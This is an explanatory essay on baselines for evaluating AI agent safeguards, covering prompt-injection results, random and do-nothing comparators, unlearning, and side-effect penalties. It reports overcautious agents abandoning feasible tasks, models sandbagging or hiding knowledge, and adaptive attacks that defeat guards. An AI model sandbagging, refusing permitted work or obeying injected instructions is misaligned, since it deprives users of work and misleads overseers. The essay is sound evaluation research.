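Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTBOUNDARY*, used a comparator that separates a guard from the software around it. They trained a model to read an agent's reasoning before each action and rewrite it where necessary. The aim was for the agent to complete authorised tasks that look risky and to stop at unauthorised actions that look routine. They also ran the same rewriting step with an untrained model. These are the results for an agent based on GPT-5.5:

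| | Risky-looking authorised tasks completed | Routine-looking unauthorised tasks handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| With the untrained rewriter | 46.7% | 87.6% |
| With the trained rewriter | 57.8% | 99.5% |

Compared with the undefended agent, the trained rewriter adds 29 points of completed work and doesn't change safety. Compared with the untrained rewriter, it adds 11 points of completed work and 12 points of safety. So most of the extra completed work comes from having any model rewrite the reasoning, and the training mainly prevents the loss of safety that rewriting would otherwise cause. Someone deciding whether to install the trained rewriter needs the undefended agent as the baseline, while a researcher who wants to know whether the training was worthwhile needs the untrained rewriter.

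The scaffold also affected these results. GPT-5.5 completed 28.1% of the authorised tasks that looked risky in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 36.6% in OpenClaw, another agent program. A team that both moved from the plain GPT-5.5 agent to OpenClaw and installed the trained rewriter would see completion rise from 28.7% to 50.3%, but only 13.7 of those 21.6 points would come from the rewriter.

A placebo edit, which leaves the meaning of the data unchanged, can show how much a guard's verdicts vary for no good reason. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) tested guards on several edited versions of each of 64 steps from AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which agents do simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks while attackers plant instructions in what the agents read. One of the edits changed only the blank space in the data. If a guard changes its verdict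 after that edit, a similar change after a meaningful edit is weak evidence that the new meaning caused it.

### Anthropic's browser agent

In November 2025, Anthropic published attack success rates for Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude use websites. An automated attacker combined injection techniques known to work and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Anthropic tested each of four models without safeguards, with the safeguards from the extension's original preview, and with improved safeguards. The safeguards scan untrusted content for hidden commands and adjust Claude's behaviour when they find any.

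| | Model only | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

For a user who moved from Sonnet 4 with the old safeguards to Opus 4.5 with the improved ones, the rate fell from 10.7% to 1.4%, or 9.3 points. How much of that is due to the better model depends on which change comes first in the calculation:

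| Order | Credited to the model | Credited to the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Model first | 10.7 − 7.6 = 3.1 points | 7.6 − 1.4 = 6.2 points |
| Safeguards first | 2.0 − 1.4 = 0.6 points | 10.7 − 2.0 = 8.7 points |

Both orders are arithmetically correct. The model gets less credit when it is counted second because the improved safeguards have already stopped most of the attacks it could have resisted. Averaging the two orders gives the model about 1.9 points and the safeguards about 7.5, but the average doesn't correspond to any choice a user faces.

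For this upgrade, the relative reductions hardly depend on the order of the changes. Changing the model cuts the attack success rate by 29% if it comes first and 30% if it comes second, and changing the safeguards cuts it by 81% or 82%. It is therefore clearer to report that the new model stops about three in ten of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, and the new safeguards stop about eight in ten.

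A guard may not reduce attacks by the same proportion on every model. The old safeguards cut the rate of successful attacks by 22% on Sonnet 4, from 13.8% to 10.7%, but by only 5% on Opus 4.5, from 8.0% to 7.6%. The same relative reduction as on Sonnet 4 would have brought the Opus 4.5 rate down to 6.2%. Each rate comes from roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so the 0.4-point fall on Opus 4.5 could easily be chance, and the difference between the 22% and 5% reductions isn't quite large enough to rule out chance either. The improved safeguards were more consistent, cutting the rate by 80% to 86% on all four models compared with the model alone.

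The percentages are shares of the attacks that each model encountered, so an attempt doesn't count if the agent gives up before opening the page with the hidden instruction. This measures resistance well, but a user's risk also depends on how often the agent reaches such pages, which can change with the model.

### Four reductions from one score

Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 include the stronger of Gray Swan's two automated attackers for coding tasks. These are the shares of its attempts that succeeded with the prompt injection probes off and on:

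| | Reasoning | Probes off | Probes on | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | On | 56.87% | 12.80% | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5 | On | 86.87% | 34.09% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 5 | On | 90.93% | 18.21% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Off | 84.94% | 17.00% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | On | 19.47% | 15.76% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Off | 40.30% | 37.51% | 7% |

Fable 5.1's score of 12.80% supports at least four different claims:

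| Comparator | Its rate | Reduction | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, probes off | 56.87% | 77% | The probes |
| Fable 5, probes on | 34.09% | 62% | The upgrade, for users who have the probes |
| Fable 5, probes off | 86.87% | 85% | The upgrade and the probes together |
| Sonnet 5, probes on | 15.76% | 19% | The choice between two current models |

The 85% figure is the most impressive, but it is the least useful because it applies only to someone who gets the new model and the probes at the same time. The table also shows that a guard doesn't make up for a susceptible model, since Sonnet 5 without probes (19.47%) does better than Fable 5 with them.

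The probes seem to help Opus 5 much more than Sonnet 5. Perhaps Sonnet 5 already resists the obvious attacks, and those that still succeed are subtle enough to evade the probes too. But that doesn't explain why the probes helped even less when Sonnet 5 worked without reasoning and was twice as vulnerable. The probes may also work less well on Sonnet 5 for reasons unrelated to its resistance. A developer who measures a guard on one model can't assume that it will help another as much.

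These rates are shares of attempts. The attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, and against Fable 5.1 it succeeded at least once in 38 scenarios without the probes and 36 with them. For Opus 5 with reasoning, the probes cut the success rate per attempt by 80%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios, as it did without them. The probes mostly raise the number of attempts an attacker needs. If every scenario were equally vulnerable, the first success against Fable 5.1 would take about two attempts without probes and eight with them. This is useful because repeated attempts are more likely to be noticed, but it gives little protection against an attacker who can try 200 times.

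When Gray Swan's older attacker was used against Sonnet 5 without reasoning, 12 of 8,000 attempts succeeded without the probes (0.15%) and 16 succeeded with them (0.20%), a difference too small to distinguish from noise. In a test of Fable 5.1 with a graphical interface, about two in 2,800 attempts succeeded (0.07%) whether the probes were on or off. Neither test could show what the probes do, because almost no attacks succeeded even without them.

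### When a different model answers

In the coding tests, the arm without probes was still partly defended. Anthropic now requires outside testers to leave its misuse filters on, so the fallback to Claude Opus 4.8 was also active. With the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests to Fable 5.1. Every successful attack in the arm without probes came through Opus 4.8, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

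An overall rate of 56.87% therefore implies that attacks succeeded in roughly 56.87 / 0.64 = 89% of the requests that Opus 4.8 answered. The probes can't have lowered Fable 5.1's own rate, which was already zero, so the 77% reduction is their effect on attacks against Opus 4.8.

A filter meant to stop misuse has thus made the product more vulnerable to prompt injection. If Anthropic relaxed the filter to divert 30% of requests instead of 64%, and each model's rate stayed the same, the overall rate would fall to about 27% without any improvement to either model or the probes. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

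The filter may have diverted the most dangerous attacks, so these results don't show that Fable 5.1 resists all of them. A fair test would give both models the same attacks with the fallback disabled.

Choosing a different comparator can't remove this problem, because the share of diverted requests also differs between models. With the older attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5 and none of those sent to Sonnet 5. Comparing Fable 5.1 with Sonnet 5 in that test is therefore close to comparing Opus 4.8 with Sonnet 5. But on Gray Swan's fixed set of attacks, the fallback made no visible difference. Attacks succeeded in 0.06% of the runs that fell back to Opus 4.8 and 0.07% of those that Fable 5.1 handled itself.

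Evaluators who don't know about the fallback can easily misread their results. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log event and not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model they had measured. Customers who used the model directly got a refusal unless they had enabled the fallback. Some evaluators tried to measure Fable 5 alone, and others measured the product with its refusals and fallbacks. Either choice is legitimate, but it has to be the same for the undefended and guarded arms of a comparison.

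### A baseline that no user gets

Anthropic also tests agents that use a browser in Claude Cowork, one of its products. The test has 110 environments with ten attempts in each, and its attacks come from earlier tests against Claude Opus 4.7.

| | No safeguards | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 0.09% |

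Cowork always runs the prompt injection probes, but Anthropic switched them off to test the setting without safeguards. A Cowork user who turns on auto mode therefore already has the probes and adds only the classifier that checks tool calls. The table has no column for the probes alone, so it doesn't show how much of the difference between the left and right columns comes from auto mode. It could be none, if the probes already stop every one of these attacks, or all of it, if they stop none.

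The left column is still useful because it shows that the attacks can work, at least against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, which the zeros in the right column can't show. It also indicates how much protection would remain if an attacker got past the safeguards, and roughly how much a developer would have after building a browser agent on the model without any guard.

The fallback affects the baseline here too. Of the 29 successful attacks on Fable 5.1 without safeguards, 20 were against Opus 4.8, which had taken over in 11% of attempts. Attacks succeeded about 17% of the time against Opus 4.8, compared with just under 1% in attempts that never fell back to another model.

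Anthropic describes the probes and the classifier in auto mode as layers that an attack has to defeat independently. But both may miss the same attacks, as with refusals and filters. Testing that would take two more arms, one with only the probes and one with only the classifier.

### Simple guards on public benchmarks

Guards don't have to be elaborate to score well. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, built two from ordinary language models with a prompt and no extra training. The Sanitizer rewrites each tool result to leave out anything that looks like a planted instruction. The Minimizer works on the other side, removing private information from the agent's tool calls when the task doesn't need it. They compared these guards with an undefended GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo, where the attack success rate is the share of attacked tasks in which the agent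 does what the attacker wants:

| Guard | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 50% | 58% |
| Injection detector | 41% | 21% | 8% |
| Minimizer | 70% | 50% | 18% |
| Sanitizer | 74% | 69% | 0% |
| Sanitizer and Minimizer | 58% | 59% | 0% |

Compared with no guard, the two guards together eliminate the attacks. But the Sanitizer alone also eliminates them, so adding the Minimizer prevents no further attacks and lowers performance on ordinary tasks by 16 points.

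The Sanitizer lowers task completion by about 9 points when there is no attack and raises it by about 19 points when there is one, because it keeps the attack from diverting the agent. At these rates, it would increase the number of completed tasks in real use only if more than about 32% of tasks contained an attack. Attacks are surely much rarer than that for most users, so they would complete fewer tasks in exchange for the protection. Bhagwatkar and colleagues looked at the nine tasks on which the Sanitizer repeatedly did worse and attributed seven to the agent's own mistakes. But random mistakes should affect the unguarded agent just as often, so they can't explain a real drop in the average. The drop may itself be due to chance, because each figure has a margin of error of 5 to 6 points.

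The detector does so badly at ordinary work because it discards too much. According to *PIPETTE* (2026), when such a detector flags a tool result, it throws away the whole result, including the data the agent needs. On τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service conversations, the detector cut the attack success rate from 56% to zero, but it also cut task completion without attacks from 52% to 7%. Judged by attack success rate alone, it would tie with the Sanitizer, under which the agent completed 59% of tasks.

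Smaller experiments show the same trade-off. In *CT0* (2026), an unguarded agent completed 23 of 32 harmless tasks, and 16 of 64 attacks on it succeeded. With a guard called S1, the agent completed 13 harmless tasks and 4 attacks succeeded. With another, S2, it completed 22 and 2 attacks succeeded. A fixed list of text patterns blocked all 64 attacks, but the agent then completed only 18 of the 64 attacked tasks, compared with 42 without a guard. The test used only two kinds of attack, which is the easiest case for a fixed list.

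How much a guard reduces task completion also depends on the benchmark. Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Defense*, compared several guards on an agent based on DeepSeek V4 Flash. On AgentDojo, DRIFT lowered the attack success rate from 49.0% to 3.7% and task completion without attacks only from 90% to 87%. On AgentDyn, it cut task completion from 73% to 28%. *ActGuard* (2026) notes that AgentDyn's tasks include legitimate instructions from third parties, so an agent whose guard ignores all outside instructions will fail many of them. Llama Guard 3, a filter made for harmful conversations, left the attack success rate on AgentDojo at 49.3%, evidently because it doesn't flag an instruction as dangerous merely for coming from the wrong person.

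Sometimes a benchmark inflates the undefended agent's attack success rate. Agent Security Bench counts an attack as successful if the agent uses one of the attacker's tools, but it forces those tools on agents that didn't select them. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose its own tools, the undefended attack success rate fell from 74% to 9%. In the original version, the Sanitizer guard had reduced the rate from 69% to 16%. Most of that reduction was in attacks that an agent free to choose its tools would have resisted without a guard.

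AgentDojo has a different flaw, which is that some attacks overwrite information that the task requires, such as the amount on a bill. The agent then fails the task even if it ignores the attacker. Correcting this and some overly strict scoring raised the undefended agent's completion rate under one kind of attack from 61% to 72%. InjecAgent, another benchmark, doesn't measure task completion, so a guard that deleted every tool result would get a perfect score on it.

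Guards have less room to improve the security of capable models. Le and colleagues left GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 out of one comparison because fixed attacks rarely succeeded on them undefended. In *AutoDojo* (2026), fixed attacks on an undefended DeepSeek-v4-Pro agent succeeded less than 10% of the time. A detector, PIGuard, reduced the rate to zero but lowered task completion from 89.5% to 54.4%. New attacks generated for the test succeeded 8.2% of the time against the guarded agent, more often than the fixed attacks had against the undefended one. Measuring how much the guard helped against the new attacks would require running them on the undefended agent too.

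The Sanitizer's attack success rate also rose from zero under stronger attacks. On AgentDojo's messaging tasks, Bhagwatkar and colleagues first tried the existing attacks, and none succeeded. They then disguised the instructions as trustworthy metadata, which raised the share of attacks that had succeeded to 12.5%. Finally, they let a language model revise the failed attacks over ten rounds using feedback from the guard, which raised it to 30%. For PromptArmor, which detects injections and cuts them out of the text, the final share was 75.5%. The Sanitizer is still clearly the better guard of the two, but neither is as close to perfect as fixed attacks suggest.

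### Changing one decision

Averages don't show whether a guard caused harm in some runs while preventing it in others. For *AgentGuard* (2026), reviewers compared 300 runs of a guarded coding agent with unguarded runs. The guard improved safety in 129 runs, and in 7 the guarded agent did something abnormal that the unguarded one hadn't. In 55 runs, the guard prevented some legitimate work, often because the agent gave up on a feasible task after a warning. But an agent can behave differently on the same task even if nothing changes, so some of the 129 improvements and 7 abnormal runs could be due to chance. Comparing pairs of unguarded runs would show how many such differences to expect.

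Branching removes part of this variation. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri et al., 2026) describes how to restore an agent's history and environment just before a critical decision and change only what happens next. In its example, a user asks an agent to send a confidential report to an outside consultant and says management has approved it, but no approval is on record. In the original run, the agent tries to send the report. In a branch, it first asks for valid approval. Other branches could warn the user, restrict the request, refer it to a person or block it. Letting the action go ahead corresponds to switching the guard off for one decision.

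Comparing types of intervention gives more detail than only comparing the agent with and without a guard. For example, blocking a request and asking for approval both keep a report from leaking, but asking for approval lets the user finish the task if the approval exists. Asif and colleagues propose choosing the least disruptive intervention that prevents the harm.

A branch is a fair comparison only if it shares the original run's history up to the point where it splits off. In *StateGuard* (2026), Asif and colleagues replay a recorded run up to the chosen step, let the agent continue live from there, and discard the branch if anything before that step differs from the original. They also separate branches they actually ran from those whose outcome they inferred from rules or only estimated. The sandbox experiment by Zhao and colleagues supports this separation, because their guard looked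 better in the estimate than when they restarted the blocked episodes.

Even a branch that someone has run measures just one part of a guard's effect. If each run contains at most one dangerous decision, the guard lowers the overall rate of harm by

p × d × (h_allow − h_block)

where p is the share of runs that reach the decision, d is the share of those decisions at which the guard intervenes, h_allow is the rate of harm if the action goes ahead, and h_block is the rate of harm if the guard blocks it. Suppose that p is 20%, d is 50%, h_allow is 90% and h_block is 30%. The branches would show a difference of 60 points, but the guard would prevent harm in only 6% of runs. Branches at dangerous decisions also don't reveal how often the guard interrupts harmless work, or whether an agent that knows about the guard would have taken a different path from the start.

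Harm can still occur after a block because agents and attackers can try again. In BLINDSPOT's tests without a guard, GPT-4o at first refused in 57% of the adversarial conversations, but in 27% of those it later carried out the harmful action. A branch that stopped at the refusal would have counted every initial refusal as safe. Each branch also needs repeated runs. When Asif and colleagues ran each test configuration once, GPT-4o failed in 23% of them; when they ran each one ten times, it failed at least once in 51%. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) points out that starting from an identical state doesn't by itself prove what caused a difference, and that a study still has to plan repeats and check for other influences.

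The same method can measure the effects of things other than guards. *ExpGuard* (2026) restarts an agent from the same point with and without a corrupted memory of earlier work, and uses the difference to train a guard that can decide without replays.

Yang and colleagues write four versions of each task with the same tools and workflow, rather than replaying runs. The versions differ in whether the task looks risky and whether the agent is authorised to do it. If an agent completes the authorised version but stops at a closely matched unauthorised one, inability is unlikely to be the reason. The researchers also tested GuardAgent, a guard that writes code to check each tool call, on the GPT-5.5 agent. It raised safe handling of routine-looking unauthorised tasks from 99.5% to 99.9%, but lowered completion of risky-looking authorised ones from 28.7% to 18.2%.

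## Random and do-nothing policies as reference points

With GuardAgent installed, the GPT-5.5 agent safely handled nearly all of Yang and colleagues' routine-looking unauthorised tasks. An agent that took no action would have scored 100% on those tasks and completed none of the authorised ones.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Researchers use do-nothing and random policies as comparators, but comparing a mitigation with either one doesn't usually show what the mitigation achieved. If a company hadn't put a guard on its shopping agent, it would have run the same agent unguarded, kept an older one or left the shopping to its staff, rather than run an agent that clicked buttons at random. The difference between the guarded agent and a random one therefore doesn't measure the guard's effect, and much of it may come from the model's ability to shop.

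Random and do-nothing policies are useful for checking a safety test because we know they have no judgement. If a mitigated agent only matches their score, that is no evidence that it can tell safe actions from unsafe ones. The score may still be accurate, since an agent that does nothing leaks no data. But a customer wants an agent that is safe while it works, and such a score doesn't show that.

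When the agent is itself the mitigation, doing nothing can be a realistic baseline. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) describes software that learns to defend a computer network, and compares it with a defender called Sleep, which never intervenes, and one called Random, which chooses among five defensive actions at random. Some networks have no automatic defender, so the comparison with Sleep measures what the software prevents, while the comparison with Random shows how much of that random actions would also have prevented.

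### Harm relative to a random player

There is a good case for making a random policy the main comparator. Anyone can run the same random agent years later, whereas companies withdraw old versions of their models and scaffolds differ between laboratories. Dividing a model's violation count by a random player's also adjusts for how many opportunities for harm a test offers, since ten violations may be a lot in a game about running a bakery but few in a game about a war.

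MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Pan and colleagues published in 2023, consists of 134 text-based games in which the player chooses actions from menus. Labels mark the actions that involve deception, killing, stealing and other harms. A harm score of 100 equals the average harm done by a player that chooses actions at random.

Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, used ten of the games to test a way of steering agents that had learned to maximise points. Classifiers estimate how likely each action is to involve a particular harm, and the steered agent chooses action a with probability

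(1 − α) × P_agent(a) + α × P_classifier(a)

When α is 0, the original agent decides alone, and when α is 1, the classifier does. Mujtaba and colleagues also tested an agent from the original benchmark that was trained with a penalty for harmful actions. This table shows points as a percentage of those available, and I calculated the last column from the published scores.

| Agent | Points | Violations (random = 100) | Fewer violations than the trained agent |
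|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 38% |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 162 | – |
| Trained with a penalty for harm | 27.7 | 106 | 35% |
| Half steered (α = 0.5) | 15.6 | 100 | 38% |
| Fully steered (α = 1) | 11.9 | 95 | 42% |

Compared with a random player, full steering looks slightly good and the training penalty looks slightly bad. But someone who wants to win these games would otherwise use the agent trained for points. Compared with that agent, the penalty prevents about a third of the violations and reduces the score by only 7%, while full steering prevents 42% of the violations and reduces the score by 60%.

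The random player is more useful here as a check on whether the 42% reduction came simply from playing badly. The totals don't rule this out, because the fully steered agent earns no more points than a random player and commits nearly as many violations. But when Mujtaba and colleagues steered each agent away from one harm at a time, the score was 50 for killing and 65 for deception, compared with 100 for a random player, so the classifiers evidently do recognise the harms they target.

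The scale can also make a competent agent look worse than it is, because it uses total violations over a whole playthrough. The trained agent's score of 162 means that it committed 62% more violations than the random agent, but it also earned about 2.5 times as many points, so it committed about 35% fewer violations per point. *TextQuests* (2025), a later benchmark of text games, reports total harm but recommends dividing by the number of steps when playthroughs differ in length. The total is still the right measure of how much harm an agent does in one game.

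A random player's harm also depends on which actions the designers include. Suppose a scene offers four actions, one of them harmful. A random player chooses the harmful action 25% of the time, so if the random player's score is set to 100, an agent that chooses it 10% of the time scores 40. If the designers add two harmful actions so absurd that the agent never picks them, the random player's rate rises to 50% and the same agent scores 20. For an agent that can type any command into a computer, there is no obvious list of actions for a random player to choose from.

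A random player's score can serve as a unit of measurement as long as the available choices stay the same. The effect of a mitigation is still the difference between two agents' scores, expressed in that unit.

### Passing a test by doing nothing

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent returning only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. Some of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the correct outcome is an unchanged booking. The do-nothing agent passes these tasks without looking up the ticket or the rules.

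Stronger models can score below this floor too. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists airline scores of 54% for Claude Opus 4.1, 30% for GPT-5 and 20% for o3. If its 50 tasks have the same 38% floor, the GPT-5 agent must have failed some tasks that an agent passes by doing nothing, and a guard that blocked all its actions would have raised its score by 8 points.

A do-nothing agent will usually get full marks on a test that scores only safety. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) classifies 24 of 40 behavioural benchmarks as safety-only.

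*BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 110 legitimate office requests that are easy to carry out harmfully. In one, a manager wants to book a meeting about an employee's poor performance, and the agent has to keep the reason out of a calendar that the whole company can read. An attempt passes if the agent finishes the job safely or stops to ask the user, and a task counts as safe only if all five attempts pass. An agent that answered every request with a question would therefore score 100%, while GPT-6 Astra scored 72.7% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 37.3%.

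Li and colleagues deliberately made passing easier because they wanted to measure harm, and they acknowledge that their main score doesn't measure usefulness. Low scores are still informative because excessive caution can't cause them. But a developer who used the benchmark to test a guard would also have to report how many attempts ended in a question.

Other tests from 2026 separate agents that act safely from agents that can't do the work. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a test for coding agents, gives some risky tasks a "capability twin", which can supply the permission or information that the risky version lacks. An agent that never acts fails the twin. If an agent succeeds at it, its harmless behaviour on the risky task is less likely to be due to inability. The benchmark also distinguishes between tasks the agent completed safely, tasks it left unfinished, and tasks where stopping was the only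 safe option.

*ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) sorts each robot run into safe success, unsafe success, safe failure or unsafe failure. A robot that never moves would normally collect only safe failures. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the same distinction to train agents that operate a computer. It multiplies a task-completion score by a safety score, which is 0 if the agent triggers a hazard and 1 otherwise, so doing nothing earns no reward. Similarly, a bare refusal earns little in OpenAI's safe-completion training.

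Reviewers can also check each run for blanket blocking. In 100 of the 129 runs in which *AgentGuard* improved safety, the agent still did all the legitimate work, which would have been impossible if the guard had blocked everything.

If the system under test judges actions instead of taking them, the equivalent of doing nothing is to give the same answer every time. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, in which a model reads 571 records of agents at work and decides whether each is unsafe. The benchmark's main score is F1, which combines precision P (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) with recall R (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

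F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

A judge that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, its precision is 0.527 and its F1 is 0.690, which is higher than the F1 of five of the 21 models tested. o3-mini, one of the best models at telling safe records from unsafe ones, recognised 97% of the safe records as safe, yet its F1 was only 0.702. If accuracy is calculated separately for safe and unsafe records and then averaged, the constant judge scores 0.5, the same as a coin toss.

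Wang and colleagues also ran AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful agent tasks, and scored models as safer the less of each task they completed. The small Llama-3.1-8B scored as the safest of 18 models, but it also had the second-lowest score on a test of scientific knowledge. The safety score doesn't include AgentHarm's separate record of refusals, so it can't distinguish a model that refused from one that tried and failed.

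### Guessing on tests of dangerous knowledge

Random guessing also sets the reference point on multiple-choice tests. Researchers use WMDP, the benchmark mentioned earlier with questions on chemical weapons, to test unlearning, which means removing or suppressing a model's dangerous knowledge. Each question has four options, so a model without the relevant knowledge should score about 25% (*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, 2025). Successful unlearning should therefore lower the score to about 25% rather than to zero.

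Ignoring this floor understates what the mitigation did. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that lowered a model's score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 26.5%. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, its expected score is

s = k + (1 − k) / 4

which gives k = (s − 0.25) / 0.75.

| | Before | After | Relative reduction |
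|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 43.1% | 26.5% | 39% |
| Estimated share known | 24.1% | 2.0% | 92% |

The second row is a rough estimate because a model may have partial knowledge, enough to rule out two options but not to identify the correct one.

A score near 25% also doesn't establish that the method removed only dangerous knowledge. In this case the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, barely moved (58.9% to 58.1%), so the method didn't broadly damage the model, but it could still have damaged ordinary reasoning about computers. *SHRED* (2026) warns that an apparently deeper loss on the cybersecurity questions can come from such wider disruption.

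On a multiple-choice test with four options per question, a score well below 25% is a warning sign that the model may be underperforming on purpose. Someone guessing at random on 100 questions would get 10 or fewer right less than once in a thousand tests. Psychologists use such low scores to detect people who fake memory loss, because someone who does much worse than chance has probably recognised the right answers and avoided them. With an AI model, testers should first rule out more ordinary explanations, such as refusals or unreadable answers that the grader marked as wrong.

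A model can hide knowledge without scoring below chance, so the lack of a below-chance score doesn't show that it is hiding nothing. Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, told three small models to underperform on questions with ten options, where chance is 10%. None scored significantly below chance in any of four subjects. Llama-3-8B mostly lost points by favouring options E and F, whatever the right answer was. When Cacioli instead asked for the least likely answer, one model's accuracy in economics fell to 2.4%, so it could avoid right answers but hadn't done so when told to underperform. Larger models may behave differently.

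Looking inside the model may help distinguish hidden knowledge from missing knowledge. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) reports a measure of whether a model internally recognises an answer. For models trained to hide what they knew, the measure stayed at 0.85 on the concealed questions, compared with 0.30 for things they had never known. After unlearning, it fell from 0.85 to 0.39 in one model, close to that model's 0.35 for unknown items.

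### The coin-toss guard

A guard can also look effective without any judgement. Imagine one that blocks each of an agent's actions with probability b = 20%, whatever the action is. If an attack needs five actions and a single block ends it, the attack succeeds with probability 0.8^5, or 33%. The guard stops 67% of such attacks. It also stops 67% of legitimate tasks that need five actions. In general, it stops a share

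1 − (1 − b)^n

of all attacks or tasks that need n actions:

| Actions needed | Share stopped |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 89% |

A guard that randomly blocks each action with 20% probability would get a respectable score on a test that includes only attacks. Adding legitimate tasks to the test usually exposes the guard, but not if the attacks are longer than the tasks. If attacks take five actions and legitimate tasks take two, the guard stops 67% of the attacks and 36% of the tasks, so it appears to tell them apart.

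A guard's results depend on how many actions it blocks and which ones. Testers should therefore compare it with random blocking at the same rate, on the same attacks and tasks, so that any advantage must come from which actions the guard blocks. Ideally, they should match the rate on legitimate actions, because the overall rate also depends on how many attacks they included. Suppose a guard stops 90% of five-action attacks and 10% of five-action legitimate tasks. Random blocking that stops the same share of legitimate tasks would block 2.1% of actions and stop only 10% of the attacks, so the other 80 points come from the guard's selection of actions to block.

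Evaluators still need to compare the guard with the undefended scaffold to measure how many attacks the guard prevents. The coin-toss guard, like the random agent, is only a reference point that nobody would use in practice.

The formula can also be used to check published results. In the CT0 experiment, the guard S1 cut completed harmless tasks from 23 to 13 and successful attacks from 16 to 4. Random blocking could produce both reductions if the attacks took about 2.4 times as many actions as the tasks, since ln(4/16) / ln(13/23) = 2.4. The guard S2 cut completed tasks only from 23 to 22 and successful attacks from 16 to 2. Random blocking could match that only if the attacks took about 47 times as many actions as the tasks. The counts are small, but S2 clearly blocked selectively. Telling whether S1 did too would require knowing how many actions the attacks and tasks took.

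Guards can block tool calls at very different rates. In *TACT-Bench* (2026), one guard blocked 7.1% of the calls it checked and another blocked 32.2%. Random blocking at those rates would stop 20% and 69% of attacks that need three checked calls, so the second guard must stop many more attacks to do better than random blocking.

All of this assumes that a block ends the attempt. If the agent may retry each blocked action once, and the coin-toss guard decides independently each time, each action gets through with probability 1 − 0.2^2 = 96%. The guard stops only 18% of five-action attacks. In practice, a block can change what the agent does next. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) reports that after a guard blocked 13 unauthorised actions, the agent went on to complete an authorised one in 12 cases. It recovered in none of the nine cases where the guard wrongly blocked an authorised action.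 Testers should therefore run the random guard on the real agent where they can, and use the formula only as a first estimate.

In the customer service experiment in *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026), software tosses a fair coin each time the agent proposes a tool call to decide whether the call is reviewed or runs directly. Since only chance decides, the reviewed and unreviewed calls are comparable, and the researchers can estimate how much a rule such as "review every cancellation" would add compared with never intervening, which is the undefended scaffold. The average result of the whole experiment is also the result of reviewing half the calls at random, so testers get that reference point without extra runs.

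### What counts as doing nothing

"Doing nothing" is ambiguous once an agent has started work. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, faced this problem when they tried to discourage agents from doing needless damage. They subtracted a penalty from the agent's reward, so that it received

r − β × d(s, s′)

where r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the current state s of the world is from a baseline state s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty. They compared three baselines:

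- The starting state: the world as it was when the agent began.
- Inaction: the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted.
- Stepwise inaction: the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action.

In one simulation, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it reaches the end and breaks. The vase is whole in the starting state but ends up broken in the inaction baseline, so an agent that has saved it keeps incurring a penalty for the difference. With most versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. With stepwise inaction, the agent was penalized at most once, when it removed the vase, and did not put it back.

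The starting state works well as a baseline in the vase simulation but fails when other people change the world. In another simulation, the belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Since eating the sushi is irreversible, some agents with this baseline took the dish off the belt to keep it from being eaten.

Stepwise inaction did best overall in these experiments, but Krakovna and colleagues point out a flaw. If an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash. Measured against that crash, spilling coffee in the car counts as no damage. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) notes more generally that inaction is not always a safe policy.

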